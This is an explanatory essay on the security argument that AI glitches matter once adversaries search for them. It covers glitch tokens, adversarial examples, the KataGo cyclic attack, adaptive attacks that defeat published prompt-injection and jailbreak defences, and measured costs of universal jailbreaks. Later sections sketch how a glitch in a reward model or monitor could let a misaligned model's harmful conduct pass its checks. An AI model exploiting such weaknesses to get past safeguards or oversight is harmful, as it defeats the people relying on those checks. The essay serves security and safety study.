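# The security argument that AI glitches become dangerous once an adversary searches for them

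## The argument and where it comes from

Neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image classifiers, get their behaviour from training data instead of rules written by a programmer. A glitch is a behaviour of a trained network that its makers did not intend and that has no close counterpart in human error. Most known glitches look harmless. The security argument is that a harmless record in ordinary use is poor evidence of safety, because an adversary searches for rare failures, steers them and combines them. Computer security professionals have long reasoned this way about software, but how far the reasoning applies to neural networks is disputed.

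### An example and two reactions to it

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, rather than as letters. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, and the model looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early language models from OpenAI, share a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) grouped the token embeddings into clusters and checked which token was nearest the centre of each. The same few strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" (with a leading space), kept turning up, even though they were unrelated to the clusters' contents.

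When the two researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat the string, it repeatedly returned "distribute" over many attempts. It returned "182" for " TheNitromeFan". A model from the GPT-3 family gave even stranger replies. It answered a request to repeat "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk", and responded to " petertodd" with a sentence about nothing being fair in this world of madness, written in capitals with a hyphen between the letters.

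Rumbelow and Watkins then ran the request on every token in the vocabulary, and ChatGPT repeated most of them correctly. After filtering, they had 374 that it could not reproduce, about 133 of them "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused". The confused ones were often fragments such as "ignty", which ChatGPT turned into "sovereignty". A tired human copyist might make the same mistake, but would not write an unrelated word such as "distribute".

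The likely cause is that the vocabulary came from one scrape of the web and the training text from a more heavily filtered collection, so some strings were common enough to get their own token but hardly ever appeared in training. One reader of the post traced several of them, including SolidGoldMagikarp, to a list of user names on the code-hosting site GitHub. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) likewise describes such tokens as present in the vocabulary but nearly or fully absent in training. The name "glitch token" came from online discussion, according to a follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp III: Glitch Token Archaeology*. By 14 February 2023 OpenAI had apparently patched ChatGPT.

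Newer models have glitch tokens too, so the problem did not end with the patch of 2023. Willison (2025), in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, pointed to a search of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The models mistook the token " Nameeee" for an emoji or a mathematical expression. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, tested every vocabulary entry of ten open models by asking each model to repeat the string, spell it and count its characters. Between 12% and 20% of entries failed at least one of these tasks. This test is much broader than Rumbelow and Watkins's, and a miscounted string is hardly bizarre. Counting alone accounts for 15% to 29% of the failures, depending on the model. Some of the other failures would trouble a user, though. In one example, a model describes an icon library when the user writes "fort awesome", and a fort-building game when the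 user leaves out the space. The paper also cites user reports of similar trouble in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

The comments under Rumbelow and Watkins's post include two opposing reactions to the original discovery. One commenter did not "understand the fuss" and suspected that the effects were uninteresting and perhaps already well understood. Another saw at least the "outer ring" of a security mindset in the work and wanted the field to cherish people who find new ways for AI systems to break. The first commenter was partly right, since the mechanism turned out to be simple and nobody got hurt. But explaining one glitch does not show how complex or harmful others could be. Nobody predicted this one, and two people came across it while working on something else.

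### Average case, worst case and the adversary

The two reactions partly answer different questions, one about the average case and the other about the worst case. If h(x) is the harm that follows from an input x, the average case is the expected value of h(x) when x is drawn from D, the distribution of inputs that ordinary users send. The worst case is the maximum of h(x) over S, the set of all inputs that anyone can send.

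Ordinary use samples from D. If a chatbot gets through a million independent conversations without a failure, then with 95% confidence, fewer than about three in a million such conversations fail (the bound is roughly 3/n for n trials without a failure). This bound is useful for ordinary users, but it is almost no help with an input in S that D practically never produces.

*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses a numerical example to show how random testing can miss failures that an adversary could find. It is a fictional dialogue between Coral, a security professional, and Amber, a philanthropist. Coral imagines a program that takes one kilobyte of input, or 8,000 bits, which allows 2^8,000 possible inputs, about 10^2,400. Suppose that 10^100 of them make the program misbehave. That is far more than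 the number of atoms in the observable universe, but only one in 10^2,300 of the possible inputs. At a billion random inputs a second, the first misbehaviour would take about 10^2,291 seconds to appear, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. Random testing therefore could not, in practice, distinguish this program from one with no bad inputs. But somebody who understands the program may be able to work out a bad input and enter it.

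In this argument, an adversary is any person, program or process that searches for inputs or situations in which a system fails in a way that serves the searcher's objective. The adversary need not be malicious. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Amber concludes that the difficulty lies in facing an opponent who may be cleverer than the programmer, and Coral corrects her, saying that the optimization matters more than the adversary. Any process that selects strongly for some outcome can push a system into states its designers never imagined, whether or not the process has intentions.

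Rumbelow and Watkins's work illustrates two ways of finding a failure, by chance and by search. They found " SolidGoldMagikarp" by chance while developing a search method. The method follows gradients (calculations of which small changes to the input make a chosen output more likely) until it has a prompt that forces the chosen completion. A reader built a variant and tried it on a paragraph about COVID-19. With only a few tokens changed, GPT-2 gave " 74" as the next token with a probability above 99.5%. An ordinary user would probably never type the altered paragraph.

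### From ant farms to AI

Yudkowsky took the phrase "security mindset" from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's essay *The Security Mindset*, which *Wired News* first published on 20 March 2008. Schneier's first example is an ant farm that Uncle Milton Industries sold without ants. The buyer filled in a card with an address, and the company posted a tube of live ants. A friend of Schneier's was surprised that ants could come by mail, but Schneier was interested that the company would send them to any address written on the card. His second example is SmartWater, a liquid with an identifier that links it to one owner, who paints it on valuables to prove that they are his. Schneier thought of painting it on somebody else's valuables and then calling the police.

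Schneier wrote that engineers ask how to make a thing work, while security people ask how to make it fail. Several readers objected that any competent engineer thinks about failure all the time. One of them, Pat Cahalan, gave the best answer in the comments under Schneier's essay. He wrote that engineers mostly study unintelligent failures, such as a flood that softens the soil or lightning that hits the line, while security people study failures that an intelligent party causes on purpose. He added that in practice it is often better to listen to the engineer, because accidents can be orders of magnitude more likely than malicious misuse. Advocates of the security mindset tend to leave this out, but it means that a security analysis of a glitch is worthwhile only where someone will actually search for it.

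An unexpected tube of ants does little harm, so why should anyone care? Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, took up this question within days in *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"* (2008). He defines a harmless failure as one where an adversary can cause an anomalous outcome that does no direct harm. He still wants to eliminate such failures, because a clever adversary can surprisingly often combine them into something dangerous.

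Felten's example is donotreply@donotreply.com, an address that companies often put in the sender's field of automatic messages when they wanted no answers. They did not own the domain donotreply.com and must have assumed that replies to it went nowhere. Then somebody registered the domain and began to receive the replies, including automatic "bounce" messages that quoted the original emails. Some of these contained bank statements, and others contained information about military bases in Iraq. A company could have avoided this by thinking through everything that might be sent to that address, or by refusing to use an address it did not control, without working out what might go wrong. Felten prefers the second course because it does not depend on anybody being clever.

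Felten's readers supplied more cases. One recalled a spammer who had told reporters that people who disliked his messages could just delete them. The public signed him up for catalogues on hundreds of websites, and he was swamped with paper. Each sign-up form had the same flaw as the ant farm, trivial by itself. Another reader described programs that mark the beginning and end of an attachment with a 32-byte string and assume that the string will never occur inside the attachment, which is true if the string is truly random. If a program instead builds the string from a machine identifier, the time and a counter, users would notice no difference, but anyone who knows those values can write a file that contains the string. The reader estimated that this changes the odds of a match from one in 2^192 to one in 100 or even shorter.

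All this illustrates the argument persuasively but provides little statistical evidence for it. Felten grants that not every harmless failure leads to big trouble, and his phrase "surprising how often" is an impression based on experience. He doesn't count the failures that became serious or the ones that stayed harmless.

The developers of OpenBSD, an unusually security-focused operating system, go further than Felten. According to Yudkowsky, they treat any bug that could crash the system as a critical security hole, without waiting for proof that an attacker could use it. The crash itself does little damage, but it worries them because it shows that they misunderstood the code. If an input crashes a component that a programmer believed no input could crash, the programmer no longer knows what else the component might do.

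This rule fits neural networks badly as it stands. OpenBSD's programmers wrote each line to do something definite, so a crash is unexpected. A language model's developers have no such line-by-line expectations, and they know before release that the model will get many things wrong. Treating every oddity as critical would also mean stopping work if a tenth or more of the vocabulary fails simple tests. But the reason behind the rule still applies. A glitch shows that the system behaves differently on some inputs than its makers intended, even before anyone knows whether an attacker could use the difference.

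Yudkowsky's main contribution, aimed at designers, was to divide the security mindset in two. Ordinary paranoia is the habit of imagining attacks and blocking each one. The deeper skill is to design a system so that its safety rests on few assumptions to begin with. He gives the example of a file of passwords. A programmer with ordinary paranoia worries that an intruder will read the file, so he hides it in a protected part of the disk and then encrypts it. The computer must now keep the key somewhere, so he hides the key too, and perhaps encrypts it. Hiding seven keys in seven places would not be much safer than hiding two, because the chances of finding them are not independent. An intruder who has managed to read two hidden files has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and will get the other five the same way.

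The better solution is to store only a one-way hash of each password, the result of a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to reverse. At login the computer hashes whatever the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash. An intruder who copies the file still cannot log in with what it contains, so the system no longer depends on keeping intruders from reading the disk. It can still fail if a user chooses "password" as a password, so Coral would go on protecting the file as a second line of defence.

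Tang and colleagues built a table that repairs known glitch tokens by splitting the same string into different tokens that the model handles well. The table fixed 85% of the glitch tokens in the ten models and cut the average share of failing vocabulary entries from 14.9% to 2.3%, without making any normal token worse. This is good engineering, but in Yudkowsky's terms it is ordinary paranoia. It works because a vocabulary is small enough for a tester to try every entry. Nobody can try every sequence of ten tokens, since GPT-2's vocabulary alone allows about 10^47 of them. The equivalent of the password hash would be a design in which it did not matter whether any sequence causes a glitch, and such a design is much harder to find for a general-purpose language model than for a login screen.

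### The five premises

Neither Schneier nor Felten was writing about neural networks, and Yudkowsky was writing mainly about machines far more capable than those of 2017. Their combined reasoning, applied to glitches, requires five premises.

1. Trained networks have glitches that some input reaches.
2. A search finds them even when they are rare.
3. What the search finds can be steered or combined to serve a purpose.
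4. Some adversary has the motive, the access and the means.
5. The result can be catastrophic.

The conclusion is that the rarity of glitches in ordinary use is weak evidence that a system is safe. A system with a clean record may well be safe, but the record alone does not establish that it is.

Each premise can fail on its own. Glitch tokens are enough to establish the first, but they also show how little follows from it. The second is less certain than it looks, as encryption shows. The key that decrypts a message is an input known to exist, and at 128 bits it is one in about 10^38, far more common than the bad inputs in Yudkowsky's example. Yet no search finds it, because a nearly correct guess looks exactly like a hopeless one. Neither the existence of a bad input nor its rarity is therefore enough to determine whether a system is safe, which depends on whether the search gets any clues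 along the way.

" SolidGoldMagikarp" does not satisfy the third premise, at least as Rumbelow and Watkins found it. A chatbot that returns "distribute" has malfunctioned, but nobody gains from it. Software attackers do turn such malfunctions into something they can program, called a weird machine, but whether neural networks allow the same is an open question at this stage of the argument. Cahalan's remark about accidents applies to the fourth premise. The fifth premise separates a nuisance from a disaster. Leaked bank statements are bad but far from catastrophic, and nothing in the ant farm or donotreply.com story bears on this premise.

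The post *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI* rejects the whole approach and raises two objections. The first is that virtually none of the failures safety researchers had proposed had been shown to happen, apart from a couple of kinds in toy systems. The second is that people who work in machine learning can take liberties, such as doubling a model's size more or less at random, that would not go well in security work or rocket engineering. The second objection fails because nobody picks a model's new size in order to break it, so the model's surviving the change is evidence only about the average case. The first objection is serious. It bears on the fourth and fifth premises, and it can be answered with demonstrations but not with analogies to email addresses.

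### Whose glitch it is, and who is searching

So far the glitch has been in a model that the public uses, but it can also be in an overseer, meaning a person or model that scores, checks or filters another model's outputs. One kind is a reward model, whose scores are used to train the model it judges. A reward model might have a glitch that makes it give very high scores to any answer containing a certain meaningless string. Typing that string would not harm a user. But training reinforces whatever earns a high score, so if the model being trained ever produces the string, training will make it do so more and more often. Under the definition given above, the training process is the adversary here, even though it has no intentions.

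The risks differ depending on who is searching for the glitches. The adversary may be a person, another AI system or, in the most contested version of the argument, a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend and would reject.

| Who searches | Glitch in the deployed model | Glitch in an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| A human attacker | The model leaks data, misuses its tools or helps with a crime | A filter passes an answer that it exists to block |
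| Another AI system | One agent takes control of another, perhaps of many at once | A monitor approves harmful work by the agent it watches |
| The training process | Little direct risk, since training changes this model and gains nothing by tricking it | The model in training learns outputs that score well and are no good |
| A misaligned model | It turns other models to its own ends | Its harmful conduct passes the checks that should catch it |

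The damage a glitch can do in a deployed model depends largely on what the model can access. A chatbot without tools can insult people, while an agent with a company's credentials can empty its accounts. The damage from an overseer's glitch depends on how much the developers rely on its verdicts. Developers may learn of a deployed model's glitch as soon as a customer complains, but an overseer's glitch can produce good scores that give them no reason to look further.

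## Why a rare failure can be easy to find on purpose

As the decryption key example showed, a bad input can exist without anyone being able to find it, so the first two premises need separate tests. Image classifiers, programs that label pictures with words such as "panda", are the best place to start because researchers have studied their failures for years and can prove part of the answer. The best-known failures are adversarial examples, inputs that somebody has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make the model mislabel them.

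### How close the errors are

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The picture is therefore a point in a space with n = 150,528 dimensions, and the distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. If separate random noise is added to each number from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with standard deviation s, the noisy picture almost always lies about s√n, or 388s, from the clean one.

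Suppose also that a classifier mislabels 1% of these noisy pictures. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) showed that the median distance from a noisy picture to the nearest error is at most −sΦ⁻¹(μ), where μ is the error rate and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. For μ = 0.01 this is 2.33s, so at least half of the noisy pictures lie within 2.33s of an error, which is about 1/167 of the length of the noise.

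The reason is easiest to see when a flat boundary separates the errors from the correct answers. Only the noise component at right angles to the boundary matters then, and it follows a bell curve with standard deviation s regardless of the number of dimensions. It exceeds 2.33s in 1% of draws, so a 1% error rate means the boundary is 2.33s from the clean picture. In half of the noisy pictures, this component points towards the boundary, so those pictures are closer to it than 2.33s. The other 150,527 components make up nearly all of the noise's length, but they run parallel to the boundary, so they don't affect the label. A theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality shows that, among all error regions with the same probability, the flat-sided one is farthest from the typical noisy picture. The bound therefore holds for error regions of any shape, and so for any classifier.

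The bound on the distance to the nearest error grows slowly as a classifier improves. It is 4.75s at an error rate of one in a million and 6.0s at one in a billion, so cutting the average error rate a thousandfold allows the nearest error to be only about a quarter farther away.

The theorem applies to noisy pictures, but people mostly submit clean ones. For a clean picture, the formula is exact only if the model is linear, meaning that its boundary is flat. Ford and colleagues tested several neural networks on two standard picture collections, and most pictures had errors at roughly the distance the linear formula predicts. When they added noise of length 31 to a photograph of a panda, one network labeled it "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of trials. The formula predicted that the nearest poodle error would be at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. One exception was a network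 for handwritten digits that had become more resistant to small changes but no better at handling noise.

An error rate can be too low to measure. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network on a toy problem in which they knew the right answer everywhere. The network had to tell which of two spheres a point was on. The spheres were in 500 dimensions and had the same centre, with radii 1 and 1.3. After 50 million training points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. By the 3/n rule, its error rate is probably below one in six million.

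A search still found mistakes. The researchers confined it to points exactly on the spheres, so the random test could have drawn any input the search tried. The nearest mistake the search found was on average 0.18 away from its random starting point on the inner sphere, while the closest two among 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. This network is a real (if artificial) example of what Yudkowsky's thought experiment described with its program with 10^100 bad inputs: a system in which a deliberate search can find mistakes that any practical random test would miss.

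Gilmer and colleagues could also see why training leaves such errors behind by building a simpler network. Its boundary is a stretched sphere with 500 coefficients, one for each axis, and the network is perfect only if every coefficient falls in a certain range. After training on a million points, it again made no mistakes on 20 million random ones, although 325 of the 500 coefficients were out of range. They estimated its error rate at about 10^-20. At a random point, coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out, but an adversary can search for a point where they don't.

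The researchers even started the simpler network from a setting with no errors and continued to train it. This lowered the average loss, which is the quantity training is meant to reduce, but raised the worst-case loss. After 1,000 steps, the search could find mistakes again.

This simpler network is also the best evidence that the first premise doesn't always hold. When the researchers trained it from an ordinary initialization on 50 million points, every coefficient ended up in range and the network had no adversarial examples. A suitable design and enough data can therefore remove the errors completely. But the researchers chose a design that already suited spheres, and nobody knows the equivalent for photographs, let alone for conversation.

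How far the geometry applies to real pictures is uncertain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats the sphere result as a warning, not a proof that robust image recognition is impossible. Real pictures are not spread evenly over a sphere, and they may lie near a much thinner surface within the space of all possible inputs. The work's answer to whether the geometry explains adversarial examples in practice is "likely not by itself".

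Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, use that thin surface to give a different explanation. A classifier can be right everywhere on the surface and wrong just off it, and in a high-dimensional space a great many directions lead off it. Glitch tokens look like a case of this, since the strings hardly ever occurred in training. The explanation does not seem to fit the mistakes on Gilmer and colleagues' spheres, which lay on the data surface itself. The first premise requires only that errors be close to ordinary inputs, and they are in both cases.

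### How a search reaches them

A nearby error can still be hard to find. A random step of length 2.33s in 150,528 dimensions moves a picture only about 0.006s towards any particular boundary, because nearly all directions run almost parallel to it. Someone trying small random changes would see no effect for a very long time. Finding the nearest error exactly is in general NP-hard, which means that the computing time for every known method grows explosively as the problem gets bigger.

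Attackers get around both difficulties. They can use any error that is near enough, even if it isn't the nearest, and the gradient can guide their search. A classifier computes a score for each label, and the gradient of that score is a list of 150,528 numbers, one per coordinate, showing how the score changes when that coordinate increases slightly. Calculating the whole list takes about as much computation as a few runs of the network. For a linear model, the gradient points straight at the boundary, so a single step of the right length crosses it. A neural network's boundary is curved, so the search takes a small step, recalculates the gradient and repeats. If a step leaves the allowed region, the search moves back into it before continuing. Gilmer and colleagues ran up to 1,000 such steps.

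A combination lock with ten dials shows how much clues can shorten a search. If the lock is silent, a thief may have to try ten billion combinations, but if each dial clicks at the correct digit, 100 trials are enough. A classifier gives an attacker similar clues, whereas good encryption does not. The classifier's developers cannot simply remove these clues, because they trained the network by using gradients to work out how to change its weights (the adjustable numbers inside it), and an attacker can use almost the same calculation to work out how to change the input.

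An attacker without access to the weights cannot calculate gradients directly, but can make small changes to the input and keep the ones that raise the score the system returns. If the system returns no scores, the attacker can still grade its replies, since a hedged refusal is closer to success than a flat one.

An attacker can also find a failure by repetition alone, without any clues, if the failure is not too rare. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A safeguard that fails 1% of the time has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 300 attempts. At an error rate of 10^-20, repetition is hopeless, and only a search with feedback has a chance of finding a failure.

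Text is harder to search than images because words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixel values can. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) still describes gradient attacks on language models as unreliable. One well-known method uses 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to construct a 20-token string. That is slow and computationally intensive by the standards of image attacks, but 256,000 is tiny compared with the roughly 10^94 strings of 20 tokens that GPT-2's vocabulary allows.

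### The Go program and the weak player

One could object that classifiers fail because they are not very good, and that a much more capable system would have no such gaps. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones, capture stones by surrounding them, and compete for territory. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A search then examines possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much KataGo searches before each move. Without any search, KataGo matches a top-100 European player, and at 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best humans.

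A threat model specifies who attacks, what they want, what they can see and change, and how much effort they can spend. Here the attacker wants to win and can only make legal moves. They can run KataGo's network on any position but cannot see or change its weights. Wang and colleagues trained a second network, the adversary, by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo for thousands of games. The adversary began with random weights and faced early, weak versions of KataGo before stronger ones.

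The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The adversary then passed as well, which ended the game while it was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo had been trained to use. After the researchers patched KataGo so that it could not pass too early, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

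A new search against the patched program used 14% as much compute as KataGo's training and produced a different strategy, the cyclic attack. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. The attack won all 1,048 games against the patched program without look-ahead, and 95.7% at 4,096 visits per move. Against the original KataGo, it won 97.3% at 4,096 visits, 82% at a million and 72% at ten million, though the last two figures come from only 50 games each. More look-ahead therefore helps, but not enough to be a practical defence, since ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

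KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of a game that it is about to lose, and often collapses only one move before the capture. The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo would easily beat, so it wins by exploiting a gap in KataGo's play rather than by playing better Go.

Two other superhuman programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but a player as weak as the adversary should not win any games against them. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then used its strategy to win more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional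 practically certain to beat anyone. Once a search has found a strategy, someone else may be able to use it without repeating the search.

Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before. KataGo had also trained by playing against itself, which is a kind of adversarial search. But its opponent was a copy with the same blind spot, so neither side had a reason to build a losing ring or attack one.

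KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the newer network and brought its win rate back to 47% at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* First, they attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained for longer on positions its developers had made by hand. Second, they put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a winning strategy and KataGo then trained against it. The third defence was a different type of network. KataGo's network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges large rings, so they trained a Go program that used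 a vision transformer, a design without that restriction.

| Defended program | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Visits per move by the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, last of the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, separately trained | 81% | 512 |
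| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, separately trained | 4% | 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 78% | 65,536 |

In the "gift" attack, which was new, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't take a stone back because of a rule against repeating positions. All the other attacks were variations on the ring, and Tseng and colleagues judge every variation easy for a human to handle. The separately trained adversary used less than 5% of the computing that had gone into the nine-round program, and the last adversary of the series used 26%.

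None of the three defences held, but they did help. A modest amount of look-ahead defeated one attacker almost entirely, as the drop from 81% to 4% in the table shows. Defending against any fixed strategy also took relatively little computing. In the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them, so a faster way to find attacks would also help the defender. The programs tested date from 2022 to mid-2024, and newer Go programs may hold up better. Still, the experiments refute the idea that superhuman average play guarantees worst-case reliability.

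### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

The original adversary's failure against the retrained KataGo could easily have been mistaken for proof that the defence worked. Defenders of image classifiers made this mistake for years. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who worked on both the noise paper and *The Attacker Moves Second*, has spent much of his career breaking their defences. By 2019, according to Ford and colleagues, researchers had published hundreds of papers on defending against adversarial examples. Ford's team, which included Carlini, knew of only one whose robustness figures a third party had confirmed.

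Many of the failed defences had merely made the gradients vanish, so the standard search got stuck and found no errors, although the errors were still there. An attacker who knew this could search in some other way. Ford and colleagues point out that measuring the error rate in random noise would have been an easy way to expose these defences, because a real improvement should have reduced it and none of them did.

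An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Nasr and colleagues argue that the field forgot the need to test defences against such attacks when it turned to language models. The concerns there are jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to do what its developer has forbidden, and prompt injections, in which a model follows instructions contained in text it was given as data. Researchers often test defences against a fixed list of old attacks, or with a standard search program that ignores how the defence works. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier.

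"The Attacker Moves Second" tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. The attack methods all repeat the same cycle: propose an input, score the result, and use the score to choose the next input. One method follows gradients, and another evolves a population of prompts. A third trains a language model to write the attacks, so the searcher is itself an AI system. The study also included a competition with more than 500 human participants.

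Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, work by adding instructions. Spotlighting marks the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive attacks more than 95%. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Most of the 12 defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero.

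| Kind of defence | Name | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% each |
| Added instructions | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% each |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% each |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
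| Hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |

These percentages describe results after a great deal of effort by an attacker, not the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing, and they gave the attacker of the filters each filter's confidence score, which real products may hide. They used different tests for different defences, so the table does not rank the defences. They also accept that filters are worth having, because filters stop unsophisticated attackers. The original claims still fail, because a defence that works only while nobody studies it does not meet the second premise.

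A simple program is better than any person at finding errors in image classifiers, but the human competitors did better than automated search against language models. On a selected set of tasks, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Ordinary computer security has always worked this way, with people inventing attacks and tools doing the repetitive work. The second premise therefore does not depend on gradients, though it does depend on someone having the skill and patience to search.

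### What it costs to break a working product

Published defences are often small academic projects, while a company's flagship model may have several layers of protection. The best public measurements of these protections come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models in cooperation with their developers. It looks for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work across a range of forbidden requests. The institute's first public overview draws on two years of such testing, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

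The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the newer of two leading models, released six months apart, was much harder to break with requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the older model, using a method that was already public. Breaking the newer one took more than seven hours, about 40 times the effort, and required a new method. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

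It also found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The seven hours are close to the best case, since biological misuse is among the most heavily defended categories. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute's team, describes one model that took about five hours to break for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. Across companies, the time for the latest models ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Models whose weights anyone can download fared much worse, because their users can remove the safeguards. Davies calls expert time "a pretty rough metric", which seems fair because it depends on who the experts are and what they have learned from earlier attacks.

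Later results have been much the same. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Later that year, according to The Decoder, the institute developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, and it worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not check the final version because of a configuration problem.

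For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would pay to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It built a toolkit that recombines known jailbreak techniques and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. For Grok 4.5, the estimate was $58 across all the domains tested and $24 for cyber attacks alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with this toolkit would cost more than $14,000.

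FAR.AI says its results do not show that the two strongest models were secure, because it tested a low-effort attacker and deliberately held some attacks back. For some models, an expert who learned from partial successes found ten times as many jailbreaks. Penligent, a security company, reports on its blog that OpenAI's own documentation for one of the two strongest models, GPT-5.6, describes universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of the UK institute's testing before launch, some developed within hours. OpenAI says it fixed those specific attacks before release. These findings are compatible with FAR.AI's results, because a toolkit of known techniques can fail against a model that a skilled person can break within hours, for the same reason that the fixed attacks failed against the 12 defences.

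Larger and more capable models seem to gain little robustness by themselves. Davies recalls that some people expected more, on the theory that a smarter model would understand what the attacker was up to. The institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition and found an R² of 0.097, which means that differences in capability account for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. The slight positive trend cannot explain a fortyfold gain in six months, which Davies attributes to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers that screen for harmful exchanges. A more capable model can even be easier to attack, for instance when it understands an encoding that a weaker monitoring model does not.

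These figures support the security argument's second premise but also limit it, because a failure that is easy to find in a laboratory is not equally easy for everyone to find outside one. Seven hours would not stop a determined group with an expert, but it may be a real obstacle for an amateur. An attacker who makes thousands of attempts also gives the company thousands of chances to notice and close the account.

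### Whether defenders could still win

Some evidence supports the most hopeful view, that developers can train adversarial examples away. By 2019, a third party had confirmed only one image defence, a form of adversarial training in which the developer searches for the worst input at every step of training and teaches the model to handle it. Wang and colleagues found that each gain against the retrained KataGo took more computing than before, and thought it plausible that much more adversarial training would make an attack infeasible. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might be enough to defend Go programs.

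The difficulty with adversarial training is coverage, because it protects against the kinds of attack that the developer searched for. Nasr and colleagues qualify their praise of it for this reason. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that it can work if the training examples are dense enough, but that the usual method, which trains on a small ball around each example, needs an inefficiently large number of them. Adversarial training can also make a model less accurate on some inputs. In Ford and colleagues' tests, an adversarially trained classifier handled noise and blur better than an ordinary one, but its accuracy on severe contrast changes was 55%, compared with 85% for the ordinary one. The range of possible attacks on a general-purpose language model is larger than anything in Go, and no list of them exists.

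Cryptography gives some reason to hope that defences for neural networks could eventually hold. For centuries people designed ciphers and others broke them, much as Carlini and others have broken neural network defences. Yet AES, which the US government adopted as its standard cipher in 2001, has withstood public attempts to break it ever since. Even at AES's shortest key length, 128 bits, trying every key would take about ten trillion years on a machine that tried a billion billion keys a second.

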